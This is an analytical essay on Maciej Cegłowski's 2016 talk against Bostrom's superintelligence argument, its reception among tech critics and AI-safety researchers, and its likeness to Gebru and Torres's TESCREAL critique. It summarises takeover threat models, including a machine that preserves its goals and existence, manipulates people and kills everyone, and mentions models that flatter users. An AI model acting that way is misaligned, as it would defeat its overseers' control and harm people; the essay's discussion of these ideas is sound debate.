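# Maciej Cegłowski's influence on skeptical and tech-critical views of AI risk

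## What did Cegłowski argue, and what in it could other critics use?

Maciej Cegłowski is a Polish-American web developer, essayist and critic of the technology industry. On 29 October 2016, he gave a talk at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference in Croatia, against the idea that a machine far cleverer than people might soon take over the world. He published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). Some researchers and investors believe that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. AI-risk skeptics doubt this, or doubt that the risk deserves priority. Skeptics have linked to the essay and quoted it ever since, as have tech critics, who write mainly about the power, business models and culture of the technology industry.

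Cegłowski came to AI risk as a tech critic. Between 2013 and 2017 he gave a series of talks against web surveillance and Silicon Valley. He makes his living from Pinboard, a paid bookmarking service he has run since 2009. In *This Guy Right Here*, the biography on his site, he calls himself "an ex-painter and computer guy" who moved from Warsaw to the United States at six.

Other tech critics were reading Cegłowski well before he turned to AI. In *The Internet's Original Sin*, published in The Atlantic in August 2014, Ethan Zuckerman apologised for the advertising-funded web, which he had helped to build by writing the code for the pop-up ad. He wrote that he had thought of that web as a fiasco since reading a lecture by Cegłowski, "an important and influential programmer and an enviably talented writer". Cegłowski had given the lecture that May in Düsseldorf at the beyond tellerrand conference,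 whose programme (*Maciej Cegłowski*, 2014) included his complaint that the internet was "getting boring and creepy". Boing Boing's *The Internet With a Human Face* (2014) recommended the lecture within days. Later, interviewing Cegłowski for Reimagining the Internet's *Maciej Ceglowski Wants a Smaller Internet for a Better World*, Zuckerman said that he taught Cegłowski's work every semester and usually introduced him as "a standup philosopher". So when Cegłowski wrote about AI risk, he already had readers who trusted him on advertising and surveillance, which probably helped the essay find an audience.

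### Bostrom's argument in six premises

Cegłowski argues against *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is a machine intellect far more capable than people in almost every field. Bostrom argues that people may build one, that they would find it very hard to control, and that it could destroy humanity while pursuing some goal of its own. Cegłowski breaks this argument into six premises and states them fairly enough that someone who agrees with Bostrom could accept most of the wording.

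Cegłowski starts with the fact that thinking minds exist, so intelligence is possible. The second premise is that the brain is ordinary matter, so engineers with enough knowledge could reproduce what it does in electronics. The third is that many kinds of mind are possible and no law of physics caps intelligence at the human level. Someone who had only ever seen animals, he says, might think nothing could run faster than a cheetah, yet a motorcycle does, and evolution could only produce a motorcycle by way of people who build things. The fourth premise is that computers can still become smaller and faster by several orders of magnitude. The fifth is that an artificial mind would work in microseconds where brains take hours, and could move into a new version of itself without relearning what it knows. The last premise is recursive self-improvement. Whatever an AI's goals, it would find it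 useful to redesign itself to be more capable, and would then use its new abilities to do so again.

If all six premises are true, a machine that reaches human level no longer needs human designers. It improves at its own pace until it hits some natural limit. If this happens fast, it is usually called an "intelligence explosion" or a "hard takeoff".

The case for catastrophe also depends on what goals a very intelligent machine would have. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had set out two theses about this. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will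 probably pursue them. These include keeping its present goals and staying in existence, since an agent that no longer exists cannot make paperclips. Together, the two theses lead to the paperclip maximizer, a machine that kills everyone without malice because it has a use for their atoms.

Cegłowski retells this with a robot that tells jokes. Its designers improve it day by day until it is funnier than any human, then go home for the weekend. By Monday it has rewritten itself so many times that its first joke kills them, and eventually the rest of humanity laughs itself to death too. He admits that this is a caricature and says he wants to "vaccinate" the audience.

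### Eleven arguments on the merits

Cegłowski then divides his case into the inside view, which judges a claim by its arguments, and the outside view, which judges it by the kind of claim it is and the people who hold it. He illustrates this with a group in robes who knock at your door and announce that a UFO is coming. After an hour of talk you may find their reasoning airtight, but you can still tell from their robes, beads and remote compound that they are a cult.

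Cegłowski makes eleven arguments from the inside view, and the first concerns the word "intelligence". In AI the term can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, a grasp of human behaviour, fluency in language or accurate prediction. He complains that believers treat it like processor speed, as though anything with more of it could do whatever a lesser mind does. If we can define intelligence only by pointing at ourselves, he argues, we don't know whether it is a quantity that a machine could maximize. Human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and a much cleverer being might sink into despair or contemplation. This is a little unfair to Bostrom, who had defined intelligence in 2012 as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. But that definition doesn't supply a unit of measurement, which talk of a machine "thousands of times" smarter does seem to need.

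Cegłowski also argues that even if intelligence does come in amounts, having more of it does not necessarily bring power over others. His first example is the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. However closely Hawking can model the cat's behaviour, he can do nothing if it does not want to go in. Cegłowski expects the objection that this is cheating because Hawking was disabled, and answers that a new AI would be in the same position, since it would be a program on a server, without a body, that has to talk people into things. He adds that an able-bodied Einstein would have to resort to force, and ends with the Australian soldiers who went after emus with machine guns in the 1930s and lost. These are probably the funniest pages of the essay, but they are weaker as argument, since people put cats into carriers every day and humans have dominated most other animals.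 The cat example does show that a gap in intelligence does not guarantee control in a particular encounter, a step that many takeover stories pass over quickly.

Cegłowski's arguments about motivation challenge Bostrom's two theses. He disputes orthogonality by arguing that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what being intelligent means. He suggests that a real paperclip maximizer would spend its time writing poems about paperclips or quarrelling about them online. His counterexample to the idea that any clever agent will want to improve itself and expand is his old roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft "between bong rips".

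Little of this contradicts what Bostrom wrote. His orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and Cegłowski is talking about which are likely, so both could be right. They do disagree about Bostrom's further remark that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. The roommate example also does little to refute Bostrom, who claims only that many agents with a wide range of goals would probably seek the same means. One idle genius with a human brain and human pleasures is weak evidence about machines. But the example does show that the believers have assumed something about motivation without proving it, which is all Cegłowski needs to show.

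Four more arguments concern how quickly an AI could improve itself. In "The Argument From Actual AI" Cegłowski observes that the successes of 2016 came from training relatively simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, and owed little to radical advances in algorithms. A trained network is opaque and has no part that someone could keep adjusting to make the whole better, so the way to improve it is to train it again on more data. This leaves no mechanism for recursive self-improvement. The argument from brain surgery makes the same point about people, since no one can find the region of the brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and become the greatest neurosurgeon alive. The argument from childhood is that minds need years of contact with the world and with other people, at the pace the world allows. The last argument uses the castaways of the sitcom *Gilligan's Island*,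 who cannot build a boat despite having a brilliant professor among them, to show that intelligence belongs to whole civilizations. Cegłowski adds that Intel's best chip designers, alone on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip.

This argument overlooks that a machine could improve AI without access to its own insides. In Cegłowski's own summary of Bostrom, the machine takes over the job of its human designers. Those designers don't operate on a trained network; they write new training code, gather data and run experiments, and a machine could do the same. The other arguments about speed hold up better, but as reasons to expect a slow rise. Cegłowski's CV now describes the essay as a critique of "hard takeoff scenarios", which is narrower than a critique of AI risk as a whole and fairly describes what these four arguments can challenge.

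The eleventh argument, "Slavic Pessimism", fits poorly with the rest, because anyone who takes superintelligence seriously would count it as a reason to worry more. Cegłowski points out that programmers cannot build a secure webcam, and that in 2016 a design flaw in code running on Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as software, cost its users tens of millions of dollars. He doubts that anyone could write flawless ethics into a machine that keeps redesigning itself, with only one chance to get it right. He quotes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky that the AI should do what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky is a founder of the rationalist community, the network around the forum LessWrong that has concerned itself with better reasoning and, from early on, with AI risk. "Now go write the code," Cegłowski jokes. AI safety researchers, some of whom later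 wrote replies to the essay, say much the same about how hard the problem is.

### The view from outside

The second half of the essay has spread at least as widely as the first, perhaps because readers can use it without having an opinion on neural networks. Cegłowski justifies its approach by citing the blogger Scott Alexander, who noticed as a young man that each crackpot history he read convinced him completely, although the histories contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that he should not trust his own sense of being convinced. Cegłowski writes that people who believe in superintelligence are often "freakishly smart" and can out-argue anyone, which he takes as a reason to look at how the belief affects them.

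Cegłowski objects to the argument that, if the future might hold trillions upon trillions of happy beings, even a minute chance of securing it outweighs anything a person could do today. For example (the figures are not Cegłowski's), a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion trillion lives would be worth a thousand trillion lives, far more than any campaign against malaria could save. He calls this a parlor trick, and says he heard similar reasoning in communist Poland, where officials explained that ordinary comforts must wait until they had fixed the world. His target is close to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, though the essay doesn't use the word. His objection works against people who argue from tiny probabilities, but not against someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten.

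He also claims that anyone who accepts AI risk must accept "an entire basket of deplorable beliefs", a play on Hillary Clinton's phrase from that autumn's election campaign. The basket holds the staples of transhumanism, the movement to transcend human limits through technology: tiny machines that can make anything, minds copied into computers, the dead brought back to life, and the galaxy colonized. "Must" is too strong, because none of the six premises mentions immortality, and a person could fear a runaway machine while thinking all the rest absurd. The claim is more accurate as a description of the ideas that were associated with AI risk in 2016.

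The essay is best known for the charge, made under the heading "Religion 2.0", that belief in superintelligence is a form of religion. Cegłowski calls it a clever one because atheists can hold it, since they imagine building a God instead of starting from one. In his account, the machine is all-knowing, all-powerful, and either benevolent or the Devil. He also finds an approaching end, a need to act now, a need for money, and four routes to eternal life. These parallels may explain why the idea appeals to people, but they don't establish whether it is true. Cegłowski's own opening example shows that a fear can resemble a doomsday fantasy and still be reasonable. In 1945, physicists asked whether an atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, which must have looked like such a fantasy from the outside. He calls this "a legitimate concern" and says the physicists could settle it because they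 understood the laws that govern nuclear reactions fairly well.

Nobody has laws like that for minds. Cegłowski calls AI risk "string theory for programmers" because it is fun to think about but can't be tested by experiment with the technology of the day, so clever people can build elaborate arguments from first principles and never find out that they are wrong. Of all his outside arguments, this one depends most on when he made it, because it stops applying once there are machines to experiment on.

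Cegłowski considers "AI cosplay", as he calls it, the most harmful effect of AI anxiety. Bostrom had listed six things that an AI would need to master in order to take over the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Cegłowski says that believers in Silicon Valley seem to be working through the same list themselves. His favourite example is Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman had also co-founded OpenAI the year before, though Cegłowski does not mention it. He describes Altman as entranced by the idea of reinventing the world from scratch, with teams redesigning cities and secret political work on the side. He compares the believers to nine-year-olds in a tent with flashlights, scared of their own shadows. Critics with no interest in hypothetical superintelligence can still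 use this passage, because it is about how powerful people behave.

### What he thought people should worry about

Along with the mockery, Cegłowski repeats a positive claim from his earlier lectures. Near the end, he writes that the pressing ethical questions in machine learning concern "how people can exploit other people", careless designers who let immoral behaviour into automated systems, and how AI affects power relations. He argues that surveillance has become a normal part of life, and that the people in charge of this new system of social control are "distracted by a crazy idea". He compares those who worry only about superintelligence to a bomb scientist so preoccupied with the risk of igniting the atmosphere that he forgets he is making nuclear weapons.

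He ties this to the AI of the day in the passage headed "Data Hunger". He argues that if more data makes AI better, anyone who wants better AI will want to collect as much data as possible, in as raw a form as possible, and will happily put microphones in people's homes. This connects the skeptical argument to the tech-critical one, because the same fact about neural networks that was meant to rule out an intelligence explosion also gives companies a reason to watch everybody. Cegłowski returned to the theme in a 2017 talk in Berlin, excerpted in Pixel Envy's *Notes From an Emergency*, where he warned that data collection combined with machine learning was "too good at catering to human nature" and asked for controls and accountability.

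Cegłowski assumes that attention to one danger takes attention from the other, and he gives no evidence for this beyond his impression of the industry. Many tech critics were ready to share that assumption.

The essay's form made it easy for other critics to borrow from. Nearly every argument has a title, takes up a few short paragraphs and makes sense on its own, so a writer can use the one about the cat or string theory without discussing the six premises. Most of the arguments come with a joke, which is easier to remember than a premise and hard to rebut without sounding humourless. Cegłowski wanted to vaccinate people, so he wrote for listeners who had not yet met Bostrom's case and gave them something to say when they did. The talk spread well beyond the conference, and Boing Boing (2016) shared it that December. Jim Nielsen (2022) made notes on the recording five years later in *Superintelligence*,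 copying out the lines on data hunger and string theory.

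## Who has cited the essay, and for what purpose?

Most of the essay's known citations come from bloggers and forum users who liked it. The most detailed scholarly use comes from an AI safety researcher who thought it was wrong. Many of those who cite the essay only link to it or quote a line, which shows that they thought it worth reading. A few rely on one of its arguments, which is much better evidence of influence.

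### Recommendations from 2016 to 2023

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and tech critic, recommended the talk on the blog Boing Boing on 23 December 2016, eight weeks after Cegłowski gave it. In the post, *AI Alarmism*, he called the talk an "expert puncturing" of the alarmists' arguments and quoted several paragraphs. They all come from the half of the essay that takes the outside view, and none from the eleven arguments on the merits. The quoted paragraphs cover the vast numbers of future lives, the excuses of communist officials, and Cegłowski's complaint that California has the highest poverty rate in the United States despite being home to Silicon Valley.

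Cegłowski says that the fear of superintelligence distracts powerful people from everyone else's problems, and Doctorow adds his own argument that it also comforts them. In Doctorow's account, a shrinking group of very rich people use the story of AI as a spiritual belief that makes the gap between themselves and everyone else seem natural, inevitable and for the best. His example is the self-cleaning toilet, whose profits never reach the toilet cleaners it puts out of work.

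This goes further than Cegłowski's essay and doesn't depend on it. Doctorow had already written an essay about the Singularity, the supposed point at which technology outruns human understanding, as a spiritual belief that can pass for a scientific prediction. He had also written a novel on the theme with Charlie Stross, *Rapture of the Nerds*. So he can't have got the comparison with religion from Cegłowski, and he probably welcomed the talk because it expressed well something he already believed.

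Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, only linked to the essay, but his case is more useful for judging its influence because he had already criticized Bostrom's book. He published his critique, *machine learning futures 6*, in May 2016, more than five months before the talk. He later added a note at the top saying that Cegłowski had given a talk in October and linking to the transcript. Earlier notes there link to another critique of Bostrom and a response to it. Lawrence doesn't say what he thought of the talk.

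Lawrence makes several points that also appear, in some version, in Cegłowski's critique. Lawrence complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence. He argues that even the simplest human juggles goals that sometimes conflict, so a machine with one simplistic goal would fall short of superintelligence. He finds it hard to separate the intelligence of individuals from that of their society. He also writes that "All our recent successes are just more compute and more data", and adds that the data is very often personal. Cegłowski doesn't use Lawrence's main argument, which is that errors pile up so fast in any forecast that extra computing power soon stops helping. Lawrence concludes that no machine could plan far ahead with the confidence that Bostrom's scenarios need.

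Lawrence made these points before Cegłowski gave the talk, so they can't have come from it. A later skeptic who makes one of them without naming Cegłowski may have taken it from the essay or from somewhere else. The same caution applies to *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall 2017), a refutation of Bostrom that appeared four months after the talk. It discusses the same six "superpowers" that Cegłowski mocked as a checklist for Silicon Valley, but takes them from Bostrom's book.

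After that, the essay turns up mostly on personal sites. Roblog (2021) reports having "dug out and re-read" it repeatedly since 2016, and especially likes the argument from Slavic pessimism. Tim Boucher, in an undated post, calls it an "excellent illustrated essay" and reprints the synopsis of the talk, which describes it as an attempt to vaccinate "the next generation of developers". Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, quoted the line about religion in May 2023 and added "Still accurate". Jim Nielsen's notes of 2022 are similar. None of these writers tests the arguments or uses them to reach a new conclusion.

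The newsletter (Roughly) Daily also presented the essay in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, as "helpful context for thinking about A.I." The title of the issue, *If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains*, is the first half of a saying that ends with many of us dying of cholera. The issue's long extracts include the atom bomb, the visitors in robes, the passage on Altman and the closing pages on surveillance and power. The newsletter replaces the essay's eleven arguments on the merits with one bracketed sentence, which says that Cegłowski looks at AI risk from the inside and the outside and favors the outside view.

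(Roughly) Daily and Doctorow, writing more than six years apart, both kept the parts of the essay about believers in superintelligence and their effect on the world, and left out the parts about whether a machine could do what Bostrom feared. A reader who knew the essay only through them would think poorly of people who worry about superintelligence but would have few reasons to think them mistaken.

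### Hacker News, 2016 to 2026

The essay has had its liveliest readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers and run by Y Combinator, the firm Altman led when Cegłowski made fun of him. A thread about the essay in December 2016 drew 580 comments, and another in November 2018 drew 248. A January 2023 post got one comment. On 1 June 2026 a user called thoughtpeddler posted the essay again, and after about six hours the post had 114 points, a score based on readers' votes.

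thoughtpeddler suspected that news about AI explained these revivals. Google had published BERT, an influential language model, shortly before the thread of 2018, and January 2023 "needs no explanation", since everyone was then talking about ChatGPT. But the thread of January 2023 is the one that nobody joined, so the theory fits badly with the numbers. Comment counts are a rough measure in any case. The 2026 discussion on Hacker News opened with a remark that cheetahs have never been known to kill an adult human, and a good part of what followed was about whether people can outrun horses.

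Those who did discuss the arguments were often harsh. Several criticized Cegłowski's example of Einstein trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. emtel pointed out that cat owners do this all the time, and that they manage it because they are smarter than cats. People can even do it to a tiger by drugging its food, which no cat could think of. Someone else replied that zookeepers have a better method. They spend months training the tiger to walk into the carrier for its dinner, then shut the door on the day of the move. One reader defended Cegłowski by saying that drugging an animal is just brute force, which he had already said Einstein would have to use. That may be true of drugging, but months of training are probably about as close as anyone can come to persuading a tiger.

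The most systematic reply came from holmesworcester, who called the essay one of the rare critiques that understands the case for AI doom, but rejected its arguments one by one. Cegłowski had said that AI would need ever more data to improve; holmesworcester answered that AI can now produce training data itself. In response to the essay's emu example, holmesworcester argued that Australia could have killed all its emus if it had cared enough, and that humans wipe out other species without meaning to. Holmesworcester also rejected the comparison to castaways on an island, because nothing limits an AI to the abilities of one person or a small group.

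cjcole had a different complaint, that the essay puts everybody who worries about AI in the same bucket as believers in Bostrom's scenario. This commenter's own fear was that unstable people would use AI systems to design and order infectious agents, which would not take a godlike machine. Cegłowski does say that his arguments are against "Bostrom-style superintelligence", but he also writes about "AI alarmism" as a cultural phenomenon. A reader in 2026 could easily take that to cover any serious worry about AI, so the misreading, if it is one, is partly his fault.

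Commenters also disagreed about what the previous ten years had shown. jjulius quoted the passage about Altman's secret political work, where Cegłowski predicts a backlash against the tech elite, and wrote "How right the author was." reducesuffering thought that the people who worried about superintelligence had turned out to be right. Animats thought that everyone had missed the real problems, such as models that flatter their users and are confidently wrong. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Cegłowski could be right about Altman even if he was wrong about superintelligence.

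The best evidence of influence in the thread is a comment by stared, who had "very often referred to" the essay when people talked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Stared thinks people raised in a Judeo-Christian culture tend to imagine such a machine as the God of Abraham, who knows everything and will judge them. Another commenter, tim333, replied that only skeptics bring up God, and that most people who expect such AI picture something more like a chess computer that can also do other kinds of thinking. Stared's comment shows someone using one of Cegłowski's arguments repeatedly over years. It also suggests that people often use the essay in conversation, which leaves no record, so a count of written citations probably understates its use.

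Boing Boing also returned to the essay in 2026, with *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*, under the byline Ellsworth Toohey. The post is a few short paragraphs, mostly quotations, this time including the cat example and the point that intelligence isn't a single quantity. It ends with what it calls Cegłowski's "real worry", that people who trust long chains of abstract reasoning are "the wrong people to be running a culture". That worry is in the essay, but the post leaves out the closing pages about surveillance and exploitation, whereas Doctorow's 2016 post at least mentioned poverty in California.

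None of these citations comes from the established press. Ethan Zuckerman praised Cegłowski in The Atlantic in 2014, but for a lecture on advertising, so his praise is not evidence of the essay's standing on AI. A major newspaper or magazine may well have published an article that relies on the essay, but unless one is found, there are no grounds for calling the essay a standard reference in journalism. It is better described as a favourite among people who build and write about the web.

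### An opponent's catalogue

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, cites the essay in his survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which compares doubts about AI risk with climate change denial and suggests ways to reduce those doubts. The survey sorts more than thirty objections into six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Yampolskiy says this taxonomy builds on and greatly expands four earlier lists, by Alan Turing, Seth Baum, Stuart Russell and Cegłowski.

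Of the four writers, only Cegłowski listed objections because he believed them. Turing collected objections to the idea of a thinking machine in 1950 in order to answer them, and Russell, a leading AI researcher, did the same with objections to worrying about AI. Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, wrote about how skepticism could become a political tool. Anyone who wants to answer the skeptics needs a compact statement of their views by someone who holds them, and the essay's short, titled arguments made it easy to use in this way.

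This shows that by 2021 at least one researcher on the other side regarded the essay as a main source for what skeptics think, but not that skeptics got their views from it. Many of the objections in the survey are older than the essay, and Yampolskiy cites other people for most of them.

Yampolskiy also doesn't treat the essay with much respect. His survey includes a long list of insults that skeptics have thrown at AI safety researchers, and a full sentence of them comes from Cegłowski, including "megalomaniacal", "AI weenies" and "nerd Apocalypse". Some of these insults originally had different targets. Yampolskiy writes that skeptics accuse AI safety experts of "quasi-sociopathic" beliefs, but Cegłowski used that word for the checklist he saw Altman and other investors following. The list also includes "alarmism", for which Yampolskiy cites Doctorow's post on Boing Boing. Doctorow was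 recommending Cegłowski's talk, and Cegłowski had used the word himself, so criticism from one talk appears in the survey as if it came from two separate skeptics.

Yampolskiy also uses Cegłowski as an example of a non-expert. He says people listen to doctors about cancer, yet in debates on AI safety they happily consider the opinions of "professional atheists", "web-developers" (here he cites the essay) and psychologists. Cegłowski has no training in the field, but Yampolskiy says most AI researchers have the wrong expertise too, because building AI is different from making it safe. By that standard hardly anyone outside AI safety is qualified to question the field, and people who think the risk is small have little reason to make a career of it. Yampolskiy also suspects many skeptics in the industry of protecting their income, which is a reasonable suspicion about AI companies but hard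 to apply to Cegłowski, who owns a bookmarking site.

Yampolskiy objects to being dismissed as a crank, but he spends several pages on skeptics' credentials, motives and biases, which Cegłowski would call the outside view, before he turns to their arguments.

Yampolskiy gives the essay only one entry of its own in his main taxonomy, the objection that nobody can do AI safety research without a superintelligent AI to experiment on. He replies that researchers, himself included, have published a good deal of such work. This doesn't quite answer the "string theory" complaint, since people can publish many papers that nobody can check by experiment.

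Yampolskiy puts most of the remaining arguments in a closing group he calls "so weak they are not worth describing". He gives eight of them by title only, including Einstein's Cat, Emus, My Roommate and Gilligan's Island. He says the names hint at the arguments' quality and leaves it to others to answer them. The joke titles helped the essay spread, but they also made it easy to dismiss. The argument from actual AI, which deals most directly with how machine learning works, has a sober title and is not among the eight. Yampolskiy does discuss the claim that self-improvement is impossible, but he cites other authors for it, including Benthall.

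Yampolskiy's survey lists Slavic Pessimism, the argument from insecure webcams, among eight arguments he calls too weak to describe, in the same year that Roblog picked it as a favourite. Yet on the survey's first page, Yampolskiy writes that much can be inferred about the safety of future AI from the "abysmal safety and security of modern software", and he points to the poor security of household devices connected to the internet. This is very nearly the same argument, although he draws the opposite lesson from it.

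## How does Cegłowski compare with Torres, Gebru and other critics?

The critics who sound most like Cegłowski today are Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres. Gebru is a computer scientist who works on bias in algorithms, and she founded the research institute DAIR to counter big technology companies' influence on AI. Torres is a philosopher and historian who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. Together they write about TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies that they hold responsible for the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They share many of Cegłowski's objections, such as those to the astronomical numbers and the promises of immortality. But neither is known to have cited him, and Torres disagrees with him on the most basic question, whether advanced AI could kill everyone.

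### Seven ideologies and their family tree

Torres explained the acronym TESCREAL to general readers in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Gebru and Torres published the full argument, "The TESCREAL bundle", in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The letters follow the rough order in which the ideologies appeared. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone". Extropianism was its first organized form, a libertarian movement that began in the late 1980s. Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion to transform the world and want to help bring it about. Modern cosmists, such as the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, want to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism is the movement around LessWrong, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and calculation. Longtermism grew out of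 effective altruism when some of its members considered how many people might live in the far future.

The acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save words. In a 2023 conversation with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres uses Bostrom as an example of why they needed it. Torres describes Bostrom as a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the singularity, is close to Goertzel, ran an institute that shared offices with effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. Torres says that writing all this out for every person in the paper was unmanageable.

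Gebru and Torres had other reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle, which Jaiswal (2025) summarizes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The ideologies share roots and many members, and their followers expect either paradise or doom. Gebru and Torres also find the prejudices of the old eugenicists throughout the community, and point to the community's influence on technology billionaires.

The eugenics claim is the most contentious part of the paper. Gebru and Torres begin with Francis Galton, who coined the word in 1883 for improving the human stock by influencing who has children. They then turn to Julian Huxley. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper section by section, Huxley wrote about "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Genetic engineering later made it possible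 to imagine improving people within a single generation and by personal choice. Gebru and Torres call this second-wave eugenics, and they see the TESCREAL bundle as an example of it. Gebru says she expected some connection between eugenics and AGI but was surprised to find a direct one in Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wanted to build a "transhuman" version.

The link between Huxley and transhumanism is well documented. Later links are harder to trace, since a person can want to buy malaria nets efficiently without holding any view on heredity. An idea with objectionable origins may also still be right. Torres has better evidence in what some leading figures have said and done more recently. Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, and later listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intellectually talented people would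 have more children. A former effective altruist reported that the movement's leaders had tested a scoring system that deducted points from people with an IQ below 120. This evidence shows that such attitudes existed near the top of these movements, but not that they are why anyone is building AGI.

Gebru and Torres rely mostly on funding to show that the ideologies they call TESCREAL influenced AI companies. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, and Demis Hassabis won Thiel's backing for DeepMind after a Singularity Summit in 2010. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year, mostly from people close to these ideologies. These links are good evidence that believers helped the companies get started. They are less useful for explaining why Microsoft and Google then spent so much more, and Torres accepts that profit is part of the explanation.

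In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. He has a point about the history. The 1955 workshop proposal that launched the field aimed at machines that could do the most advanced human thinking, two years before Huxley's essay. Torres replies that whether the work is polemical depends on the reader, and that the movement's conduct is good reason to be upset.

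Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a product against the job it has to do, so they argue that nobody can design adequate safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. One of their examples is Galactica, a Meta model that was supposed to summarize papers, solve mathematics problems and do much else. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose instead.

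Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, concludes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label has some explanatory value. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives, but both assume that the future will soon get very strange and that intelligence should spread to the stars. Brennan says a medieval peasant would similarly notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some background assumptions as if they held all the same beliefs. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres's definition makes this mistake easy, because it counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a "TESCREAList". That could include someone who reads LessWrong and gives to a malaria charity on an effective altruist's advice.

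### Torres's case against longtermism

Torres has a separate argument against longtermism, which would still stand if the acronym had never existed. It starts from Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, living in computer simulations. About 1.3 billion people live in severe poverty today, which is almost nothing by comparison. Bostrom also calculated what a tiny contribution to safety would be worth. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future with 10⁵² lives in it, and someone reduces the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Bostrom put the value of this at a hundred billion times a billion human lives. (Multiplying out the figures as Torres gives them comes to 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than Bostrom said.)

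Torres thinks this way of counting makes real disasters look trivial. Bostrom once called the worst catastrophes of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they did not change humanity's long-term prospects. On the same reasoning, the worst thing about an AI catastrophe would be the trillions of people who never come to exist, and the deaths of the eight billion alive now would matter much less. This reasoning assumes that failing to create a happy person is a loss in roughly the way a death is. Torres says that, on closer study, the philosophical arguments for longtermism turned out to be much weaker than its influence would suggest.

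Torres also fears what longtermists might do. Torres read about utopian movements that became violent and noticed that many had combined a vision of paradise with a willingness to weigh costs against benefits. By that reasoning, a paradise of almost unlimited value could justify almost any means. The most alarming example in the Truthdig article is Yudkowsky's answer when asked how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky said that enough people should survive to keep the species going, because then humanity might still reach the stars. Torres insists that people can care about future generations, and so about climate change and nuclear waste, without accepting any duty to fill the universe with people.

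Brennan replies on behalf of longtermists that it is hard to hold common-sense views about climate change without giving weight to people who don't exist yet. Brennan says that effective altruist funders divide their money between helping present and future people, and that most things that help people now, such as education and avoiding wars between great powers, also help in the long run. Brennan adds that longtermism gives anyone who puts the chance of extinction from climate change at one in a thousand, as the philosopher Toby Ord does, more reason to act on it. Brennan sees the real disagreement as a factual one about whether AI might kill everyone within a few decades.

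Brennan also denies that any significant number of people have reorganized their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Philosophers in these movements do discuss such cases, but mostly as paradoxes to solve. A 2025 journal article by Torres somewhat supports Brennan on this point, since it cites much higher estimates. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten, and Yudkowsky's estimate is more than 95%.

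Still, Torres did not invent the strong version of the view. In 2019 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote that we may ignore an action's effects over the first hundred or even thousand years when judging it. Brennan is probably right about how most longtermists behave, and Torres is probably right about where their stated principles could lead. Torres accuses longtermists of sacrificing the living, and Brennan makes the same charge against Torres, who has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation. For most of history, half of all children died before fifteen, and it took technology and economic growth to change that.

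### Influence or common ancestry?

Torres's Truthdig article covers much of the same ground as Cegłowski's essay but never mentions him. Brennan's critique and Religion News Service's long account of Torres's views don't mention him either. The First Monday paper or one of Torres's books may cite him. Unless one of them does, the connection is only a resemblance, and nobody has shown that Cegłowski influenced either author.

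A missing citation is weak evidence against influence by itself, since people forget where they first met an idea. But influence looks unlikely here because Gebru and Torres can both trace their views to other sources. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru remembers talking, more than ten years earlier, to someone just back from an effective altruism conference, who told her that even a minute chance of a superintelligence wanting to wipe us out made AI the most important thing to work on, because so many people would live in the future. "This is ridiculous," she thought. If she has the date about right, she rejected the argument from tiny probabilities several years before Cegłowski gave his talk. Her account also means that at least one person made the argument in earnest, whatever philosophers were doing with it.

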